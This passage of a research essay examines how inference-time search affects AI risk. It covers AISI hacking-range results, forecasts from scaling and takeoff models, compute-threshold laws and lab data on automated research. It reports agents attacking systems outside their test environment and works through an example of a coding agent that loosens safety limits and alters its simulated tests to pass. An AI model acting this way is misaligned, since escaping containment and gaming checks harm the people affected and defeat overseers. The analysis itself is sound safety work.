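Ord made a more cautious forecast in 2026. He expected a little slowing that year and an appreciable slowdown only from 2027. By his estimate, RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again with the compute companies already had. The index's straight-line trend doesn't show even the slight slowing, but it is too early to test his forecast for 2027 onward. Ord also said that scores which ignore cost might keep rising after progress at a fixed price had slowed, so the index may not show such a slowdown.

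Spending is still rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that this spending is growing fourfold a year. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew only 2.6 times, with the rest coming from more efficient use. The heaviest users are increasing their use even faster. Measured at list prices, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so they will have to slow down soon, however valuable the extra work is to them.

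## Would search make dangerous abilities arrive more gradually and with more warning?

High running costs could give people time to prepare for an attack before it becomes cheap. Extra inference compute might even show a laboratory what its next model will be able to do before it trains that model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests in 2026 that allow a partial check of these ideas. Larger budgets revealed abilities early, but they did not prepare AISI for its most important result.

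### Using today's model to preview the next

Before reasoning models, a company could find out what a larger model could do only by training it. Several dangerous abilities might appear together, in a model that had not yet had any safety training. In 2024, after o1 came out, some people on AI safety forums pointed out that search lets a company look for these abilities earlier, by running its current model, which it has already tested and trained to behave well, with 100 times the usual inference compute. If the model still can't design a biological weapon, its successor probably won't be able to on an ordinary budget. If it can, the company finds out before it trains the successor. Dangerous abilities would then tend to appear one at a time.

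A hundredfold increase may not be enough. In the essay for Forethought, Ord gives a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of compute:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 100 times the inference compute has about the same effect as 25 times the pre-training compute (0.7 × 2 = 1.4 orders of magnitude). Previewing a model with 100 times the pre-training compute would take about 700 times the inference compute. A test that normally costs $10 would then cost only about $7,000. Time is the bigger problem. If an attempt normally takes a day and all the extra compute goes into one long chain of thought, the preview would take almost two years. Parallel attempts would finish much sooner, but they add less ability per token.

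A weaker model may also fail however long it thinks. No amount of inference compute would let GPT-2 pass the AIME mathematics exam. Defenders of the preview argument reply that GPT-2 never learned to use a long chain of thought, and that a model of its size might do far better if it had. But that would take more training, which the preview was supposed to replace. GPT-5's plateau on FrontierMath suggests that there are limits to what reasoning models can gain from longer thinking too.

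Previews can therefore prove that an ability exists but can't rule it out in the next model, because the current model may have reached a plateau that its successor will pass. A failed preview also applies only to the successor's ordinary compute budget, and an attacker could give the successor 100 times that amount too.

A better method would also make the forecast too low. If scores rise by ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, a technique that uses compute 100 times as efficiently would raise them by 20 points at once, and no test of the old technique would have predicted the jump. An AI's own search might find such a technique. The existing trend is therefore better treated as a minimum for future progress than as a forecast.

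Finally, testing for a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. Testers can reduce the risk by asking for a design without building it, or by using a simulation. These methods suit hacking, because testers can see clearly whether an attack worked on a simulated network, but they suit biology much less, because confirming that a design is dangerous might require the experiments that testers want to avoid. Simulations can also fail to contain a model, as OpenAI found when 1,200 of its agents attacked systems outside their test environment.

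### What larger budgets revealed about hacking

AISI's simplest hacking tests are short exercises that each involve a few skills. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, with the limit on each attempt raised to 50 million tokens, models solved about 8% of these tasks only after using more than 10 million. Until November 2025, larger token budgets had made little difference because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so many people could have afforded the extra ability.

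The best evidence that search can preview later abilities comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, called its time horizon. For the best models, the horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Horizons at the smaller budget had been doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. A tester using 20 times as many tokens could therefore see abilities about a year before they would appear at the smaller budget.

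The year of warning may be shorter, because progress has repeatedly been faster than the trend predicted. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and AISI later reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even that trend. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. An old model's performance with a large budget may therefore be a fair guide to how a new model will perform with a small budget, but not with a large one.

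AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through without help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A gain of that size is equivalent to between five months and a year of progress between models, depending on whether that progress is exponential or linear.

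The best run by any of these models reached 22 steps. If Opus 4.6 gained the full 59%, a tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps to its average. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 70 billion tokens to average all 32. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 came out, Mythos Preview finished the range within AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six. Larger budgets had shown that models were getting closer, but seeing the complete attack in advance with Opus 4.6 might have taken several hundred times as many tokens as Mythos Preview used.

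The token limit also affected whether testers saw the success. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have shown no completions. AISI finds that the tokens needed for a task grow roughly in line with the time it would take a person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are likely to include serious attacks.

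### The jump on Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has stronger security, and unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, its designers did not leave a way in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

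| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The underlying change may have been smaller than this sudden jump suggests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Sol and Astra on three groups of narrower tests. Their average success rates were 94% and 100% on the first group, 85% and 100% on the second, and 51% and 52% on the third.

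Small differences like these can decide the result of a long attack, because errors compound. If an attack has 20 stages, a model that gets each stage right 85% of the time succeeds in about 4% of attempts, while a model that gets each right 99% of the time succeeds in 82%. The weaker model would fail 12 attempts in a row about 60% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. If Sol was in this position, running more attempts would have revealed the danger.

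However, some evidence suggests that the Astra models were doing something new. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI found both models carrying out "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Extra attempts help little if a model never tries the right kind of approach. But AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the result doesn't refute the preview argument. Testing that argument properly would require running Sol with several hundred times its usual budget.

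The result surprised even AISI, which had spent five months building Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The warning before GPT-6 Astra's release came from tests of Astra itself. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of hacking ability. It had rated Sol and earlier models one level lower. Testing a finished model before release is useful, but it gives much less notice than a preview would, because the dangerous model already exists.

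The costs also count against the expectation that dangerous abilities would be expensive at first. At the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer, $429 buys less than four hours of work. The median cost had fallen to $168 by the time AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

Real attacks would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Some difficult steps therefore remain, and defenders can still look for early signs that models are close to managing them.

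### Fewer copies at a higher price

The chips that train a large model can later run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the number in the millions, and Ord uses it to gauge how much a new model could change the world on its first day. If every task needs 100 times the inference compute, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once, so they could run 10,000 copies instead of a million.

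In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd reconsiders a well-known scenario by Holden Karnofsky, in which human-level AIs defeat humanity through numbers and speed. Karnofsky assumed that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year. Kidd expected models to cost about 1,000 times more to run than people had assumed, which would reduce that number to a few hundred thousand. This made Kidd less worried about large numbers of AIs and slightly more worried about a few exceptionally clever ones.

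The 1% figure assumes that every task needs the longest search. If a share q of tasks needs r times the usual compute and the rest need the usual amount, the same chips can do

1 / (1 − q + qr)

times as many tasks as before. When q is 1 and r is 100, this is 1%. When only one task in a hundred needs the long search, it is about 50%. A company that saves its long searches for the hardest problems could still run a very large fleet.

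Each copy would also work faster than a person. Suppose a person thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day, while a model writes 100 tokens per second without stopping, or 300 times as many tokens a day. Even if the model needs 100 times as many tokens for the same job, it finishes three times as fast, so 10,000 copies would do the work of about 30,000 people. That is enough to staff a very large research laboratory, but not enough for the conquest in Karnofsky's scenario.

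The limit on how many copies can run at once would also loosen quickly. The world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, and three years at that rate would offset a hundredfold increase in compute per task. Searches that use a lot of compute also give companies a reason to build more chips, which would then be available to run later, more efficient models.

Ord also suggests that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and world leaders could see demonstrations, before the systems changed the economy. A system that cost much less than a person would leave less time, because its owner could spend the profits on running more copies, which would earn still more.

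The waiting period would probably be short because prices fall fast. An AI that first did a task for $50,000 would match a person's price of $5,000 after one year if prices fell tenfold a year, or after about 17 months if they fell fivefold. Software has shown little sign of a waiting period, since METR's data suggest that successful runs typically cost a few per cent of what a person would charge.

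A company might also respond to high costs by keeping its best model private and using it to train a cheaper successor, as Gwern suggested. The slow and expensive stage may well still happen, but only insiders would see it. Ord discusses a similar possibility, in which the public and policymakers can't try the most capable systems and so are less prepared when a much better one suddenly appears. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, for example, came from a model that nobody outside the company could use.

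### Why a gradual takeoff would start earlier

Even if search makes takeoff more gradual, it could bring human-level AI sooner. In a gradual takeoff, AI is useful before it reaches human level. It speeds up research, attracts investment and takes over other work, which frees more people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, earlier systems contribute little, so people have to do almost all the research.

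Suppose human-level AI requires 100 units of research, and people working alone complete five units a year. They would need 20 years. If AI tools instead raise the yearly output by 10% each year, starting from the same five units, the total after n years is

5 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

which passes 100 in the twelfth year. The gradual takeoff brings human-level AI about eight years earlier, although the research needed is the same.

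This assumes that both worlds start at the same point and need the same amount of work. If they instead reached a halfway stage in the same year, and the gradual world took longer to cover the rest, human-level AI could arrive later in the gradual world. The effect would also be weaker if companies were already spending as much on research as they usefully could, because early successes could not attract more spending.

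If the effect is real, search gives people less time to prepare but more information about what is coming. In the example, they lose eight years but spend part of the remaining twelve with weaker systems they can study. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long each warning lasts. In hacking, at most seven months passed between the first complete attack on a weakly defended network and reliable success against a hardened one. That is long enough for a company to fix many known faults, but a government would struggle to pass a law in that time.

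### Laws based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because developers can measure it before anyone uses the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A US executive order used the same threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

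Search weakens the link between training compute and ability. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below both thresholds. By the rule of thumb, running it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute is equivalent to adding 2.8 orders of magnitude of pre-training, which would put it close to a model trained with 10²⁷. Most small models would stop improving long before that point. Smaller substitutions are more realistic. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison on science questions, models made up for a tenfold difference in training compute by using about 14 times as many tokens.

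The legal thresholds include some of the compute used to develop a model, but not the searches that customers run once it is finished. The EU's law counts compute that a developer uses to generate training data, and California's counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ord points out that counting customers' searches would be awkward, because the same model would be above the threshold for a customer with a hard problem and below it for one who wanted a recipe. He suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models whose training lets them benefit from long searches, but this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

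In Europe, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. Judging those abilities requires tests with realistic budgets. AISI notes that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could put it in a different risk category. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets. Those results would show what almost anyone could do with a small budget as well as what a wealthy attacker could do with a large one.

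The thresholds still cover the leading companies, whose largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations. But they leave gaps for smaller models and for models that companies keep for themselves. Ord notes that the EU's threshold brings oversight only when a company deploys a model. California's law goes a little further by requiring large developers to give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

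### Open and stolen models

Search also changes what someone gains by obtaining a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. When a model's ability comes from pre-training, its developer has already paid most of the cost, but a model that has to think for a long time is expensive for its new owner to run, so Ord expects both open and stolen weights to matter less. Kidd adds that a smaller model would be easier to smuggle out of a data centre, but a terrorist group might not be able to afford to run it. A government could, and the country with the most chips would get the most out of it.

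That reasoning holds for anyone who wants to run a model at scale, but much less for an attacker with a single target, who may need only one success. GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $429. If a stolen model were 100 times less efficient, an attack would cost about $43,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

Openly released models are also not far behind. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best models released four months before it, according to AISI. The Decoder reports that the gap on The Last Ones is about seven months and that open models cost far less to run. If the same gaps apply to Zero Energy, an open model could solve it four to seven months after AISI's November test, between March and June 2027.

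Until then, the company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and check who is asking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want more help with security work, according to Thesis9. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can add such controls or take the weights back. As inference compute gets cheaper, the owners of those copies can also afford longer searches with the same model, so a model that is safe to release in 2026 may be dangerous by 2028.

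## Could search speed up AI research enough to cause a sudden takeoff?

A company can use its best model to build the next one, even without releasing it. If the new model is a better researcher, it can build its successor faster, and so on. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software, such as better algorithms and training data, because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

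Search could speed up this loop by getting better research out of an existing model, but it also takes chips away from other parts of the research.

### When does the loop speed up?

Economists' models of innovation give a simple condition. Let A be the quality of a company's software, for example how much useful work it gets from each chip, and let E be its research effort, counted in researchers. Software then improves at the rate

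dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ is how strongly the speed of research responds to extra researchers, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β.

Doubling the research effort multiplies this growth rate by 2^λ. As the software improves, further ideas get harder to find and growth slows again. It is back at its original rate once A has doubled

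r = λ / β

times. So r is the number of software doublings that each doubling of research effort can sustain.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on the software, because doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of software efficiency, which in turn more than doubles effort, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. The table shows one case of each over nine doublings of efficiency, a 512-fold improvement. Both start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of AI training.

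| | Above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.70 and 1.00 |
| r | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | about two weeks | 2 years |
| All nine | 17 months | 9 years |

The values above the line come from Chan and colleagues, who averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. By the end of the 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

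The estimates are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. They counted researchers by the names on published papers. Companies were also buying far more chips during the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute, which would make the estimates of r too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pre-training, which would make them too low.

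The value of λ is also suspiciously high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though people working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ord's results for swarms of cooperating agents implied a λ of only 0.5 to 0.7. If λ is 0.6 and r stays at 1.39, progress still accelerates, but it takes about three years, instead of 17 months, to become ten times as fast.

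### What does search add?

The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how much inference compute each one uses. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if models become as good as human experts without costing more to run. If every task takes 100 times the inference compute, the same chips support 200,000, which is still far more than the few thousand researchers a leading company employs.

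Whether 200,000 careful researchers would achieve more than 20 million hasty ones depends on the kind of search. A hundred independent attempts at one problem are at most a hundred times as likely to succeed as a single attempt. A company that wants to solve as many problems as possible therefore does at least as well by trying a hundred equally hard problems once each. Concentrating on one problem is worthwhile if later attempts can build on earlier ones, if that problem is holding up everything else, or if wrong answers are hard to detect.

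In AI research, detecting a wrong answer often takes a lot of compute. Testing an idea can mean training a model, which uses the same chips that are needed to generate ideas. Suppose a company has a million chip-hours a day. A quick idea takes one chip-hour to generate and works 1% of the time, while an idea from a long search takes 100 chip-hours and works 5% of the time.

| Cost of testing one idea | Quick ideas (1 times the compute) | Searched ideas (100 times the compute) |
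|---|---|---|
| 10 chip-hours | 90,909 tested, 909 work | 9,091 tested, 455 work |
| 1,000 chip-hours | 999 tested, 10 work | 909 tested, 45 work |

When tests are cheap, the company should try everything and see what works. When they are expensive, a hundredfold increase in thinking adds only 10% to the cost of each idea and yields more than four times as many successes. In general, if quick thinking costs c, a test costs e, and search multiplies the thinking by s and the success rate by m, search is worthwhile when

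m > (s·c + e) / (c + e)

Chips move easily between uses like these. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing it gave to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), growth in work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. So even at a very rich company, extra search uses chips that researchers would otherwise use for other work.

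### A burst or an explosion?

Making every automated researcher five times as productive would speed up research considerably but would not change r, because it multiplies E by a constant and r depends only on how E and A grow together.

In the case below the line, where r is 0.7, a fivefold gain from search cuts the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 1.5. Each later doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so after five or six doublings the pace is back to about one every 4.5 months. By then, the company has made in 13 months the progress that would have taken about 41 without search. People outside the company might well see this as a sudden takeoff, but the speedup would fade by itself. If r were above 1, an explosion would happen even without the gain from search, but the gain would make it happen sooner.

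Search could turn a burst into an explosion if better models also made better use of it. There is some evidence for this, since AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from a large token budget in hacking tests. Each doubling of A would then more than double the effective research effort. To keep progress accelerating, each doubling of A has to multiply the effort by more than

2^(1/r)

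which is 2.7 when r is 0.7. Nobody has measured this for AI research. Repeated distillation would have a similar effect if each model could absorb what the last one found by searching, but the evidence that language models can keep doing so is still thin.

### Experiments as the bottleneck

All of these calculations let research effort grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and Wu, whose analysis Chan and colleagues report, found that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a test is convincing only if it uses 1% of the compute of a full training run, and a company has enough chips for ten full runs a year. It can run 1,000 tests a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or 20 million. Better algorithms don't help, because they make the tests and the full runs more efficient by the same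 proportion.

The argument is much weaker if small experiments are a good guide to large ones. If each test needed only 0.01% of the compute of a full training run, the same chips could run 100,000 tests. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains only in large training runs, so a company that relied on small tests might have passed it over. Search could help by finding better ways to extrapolate, or by picking the most promising 1,000 tests. In some situations, AI systems already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

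Other parts of research can hold up the rest in the same way. If AI makes a share a of the work s times as fast, and the rest goes on as before, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. When a is 70%, even infinitely fast AI makes research only 3.3 times as fast. Anthropic has already seen a case of this, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*: as Claude wrote more code, the people reviewing the code became the constraint.

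Estimates differ widely on how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if everyone at Anthropic worked about five times as fast. It puts the speedup needed for that doubling at about eight times in the AI Futures Project's model, and takes Anthropic's own statement to imply about 40 times. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, making everyone ten times as fast would multiply progress by 2.7 on the first estimate, 2.2 on the second and 1.5 on the third. People who agree about how good automated researchers are can therefore still disagree about whether they would speed up progress dramatically.

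### Estimates of takeoff

Tom Davidson's compute-centred takeoff model was an early attempt to combine such effects. According to Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, it measured takeoff mainly by world economic output, although it also modelled software and hardware. Later models deal more directly with research. In one from 2026, Davidson and three co-authors find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

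The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimates that takeoff would last about 1.5 years at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that this period runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

That estimate assumes that the stock of chips grows. In Gan's simplified version, a company's compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. By the end, AI also does research ten times as fast as it did at the start with the same compute. Removing the growth in compute from Gan's equations lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to about 32. Removing the improvement in AI's research ability instead lengthens it to about 30. So new chips shorten the takeoff about as much as the feedback loop does, at least in this version.

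Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the more extreme prediction that A becomes infinite by a definite date, which follows from the simple equation when r is above 1. Few people take this literally, but Ord shows that it depends on treating the loop as continuous, when in fact a new model can contribute only after someone has designed and trained it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and proves that A can become infinite in finite time only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

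Suppose software doubles in every round, the first round takes four months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into eight months. If no round can take less than a month, software ends up doubling every month, which is a 4,096-fold improvement each year. The real minimum could be longer, since large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can partly get around this by improving the same model several times after pre-training.

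In Ord's calculation, the longer thinking that search requires may make each new model a bigger improvement, but it also lengthens each round of research, and shorter rounds matter more than bigger improvements for the most explosive kind of growth. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. This would still not be safe, because even a tenfold speedup in research would give the world a decade of progress every year.

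Even if software improves very fast, it might take a while to change much else. Cotra describes a fast view in which AI far beyond human ability arrives within months of automated AI research, and then invents centuries' worth of physical technology in months or less. In the slow view, the loop takes off only when AI can also automate the physical work of making chips and everything they depend on, which takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, because automated research might do little more than keep progress from slowing down.

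### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can show whether a model is good at research tasks, but not whether it is speeding up a company's progress. AI companies have begun to publish data from their own staff's work.

OpenAI's figures describe how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier reads the records, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

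Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention.

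OpenAI is spending heavily on this help. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of inference compute a day at list prices, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

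A doubled success rate doesn't mean research goes twice as fast. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. The classifier's results also leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Most importantly, the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of people's time and become the new bottleneck. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. It also found that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they had many more chips to run them on.

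Anthropic uses ratings from its own models to estimate the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Even if Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed list of work and done it instantly, the remaining work would have limited the company to 1.35 times its old speed, by Amdahl's law. The real effect could be smaller if Claude mostly leads extra projects that nobody would otherwise have done, or larger because Claude also helps people with the other 74%.

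Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, but that it still implies researchers were more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Asking staff how much faster they work has problems too. METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people took it and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

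METR's own study of Anthropic comes closer to measuring progress, because it tracks how quickly the models improved instead of how much work the agents did. It estimates that the pace roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.8 times. By the two lower estimates of how labour affects progress, this would require staff to work four to six times as fast as they could without AI.

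Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version, it put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

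Even a reliable doubling of the pace would not show that r is above 1. People still do part of the research, companies keep adding chips, and a burst looks much like an explosion at first. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless researchers already know what form the growth will take. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, but newer systems are probably getting close. The companies' figures also don't separate the effect of search from that of better models. A company could separate them by giving some research teams a tenth of their usual inference compute for a few months and measuring how much less they discovered.

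## Is a system that searches more dangerous at the same level of ability?

Suppose two AI systems maintain a company's software equally well. One learned by imitating experienced engineers. The other tries many plans and keeps whichever scores best, so it may choose one that no engineer would consider. That plan could be an elegant repair, or it could stop the fault reports without fixing the fault. Reasoning models sometimes cheat this way, but equally able models differ so much in how often they do it that search alone can't explain it.

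### Planners and imitators

In late 2023, Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that the language models of the time were poor evidence about the systems described in older arguments about AI risk. Those systems consider the effects of different actions and search for the ones that best achieve their goals. Ruthenis thought language models did not do this, and that developers could make them 1,000 times larger without creating an agent. The same limitation would keep them from inventing whole new fields of science. Anyone who removed it would therefore also remove the reason for thinking the models safe, and might not notice, because the change could look like a small adjustment to a familiar design.

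One commenter objected that AI no smarter than people could still transform research if it was cheap and ran 100 times as fast. The same commenter suggested that a language model might do all its serious planning in written text, which people could read, because it couldn't plan within a single pass through its network. The commenter put the chance that this would be true of an AI able to automate research and development at about 15%. Another reader thought the chance was much higher, partly because network designs that are efficient to train can do only limited work in each pass. A third replied that visible reasoning helps only if it is reliable, and that developers were not on course to make it reliable.

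Ruthenis expected planning through written text to need too much computation, and thought a new kind of network would probably come first. Instead, reinforcement learning taught ordinary language models to plan in writing, and their successors have solved famous open problems. Ruthenis was right that the good behaviour of 2023 chatbots is weak evidence of how such systems will behave. But because these systems are language models, researchers can now test them directly.

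Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical version of the worry. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only outcomes, whereas training a model to imitate people scores its actions. In their example, a coding agent runs a power grid and earns a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because it could hardly write a change the company would accept.

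Marklund and colleagues then ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences to keep it above a chosen safety threshold. They prove that the information needed is at least

D / p

bits. Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion, designers need at least four billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is quite manageable. Marklund and colleagues expect far more, because they count an entire history of observations as one outcome, and describing that could take terabytes.

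The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but it still treats the groups as independent. People generalise much better than that, since someone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that most are. The theorem is therefore better at explaining how a capable planner could cause a catastrophe than at showing how likely one is.

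An imitator avoids this problem partly because it is less able. For the hardest tasks, there may be no equally able imitator to choose instead. For example, nobody had written down a proof of the Navier–Stokes result for a model to copy. An equally able imitator is more realistic for routine software work, which people already do well.

### When a better score means a worse result

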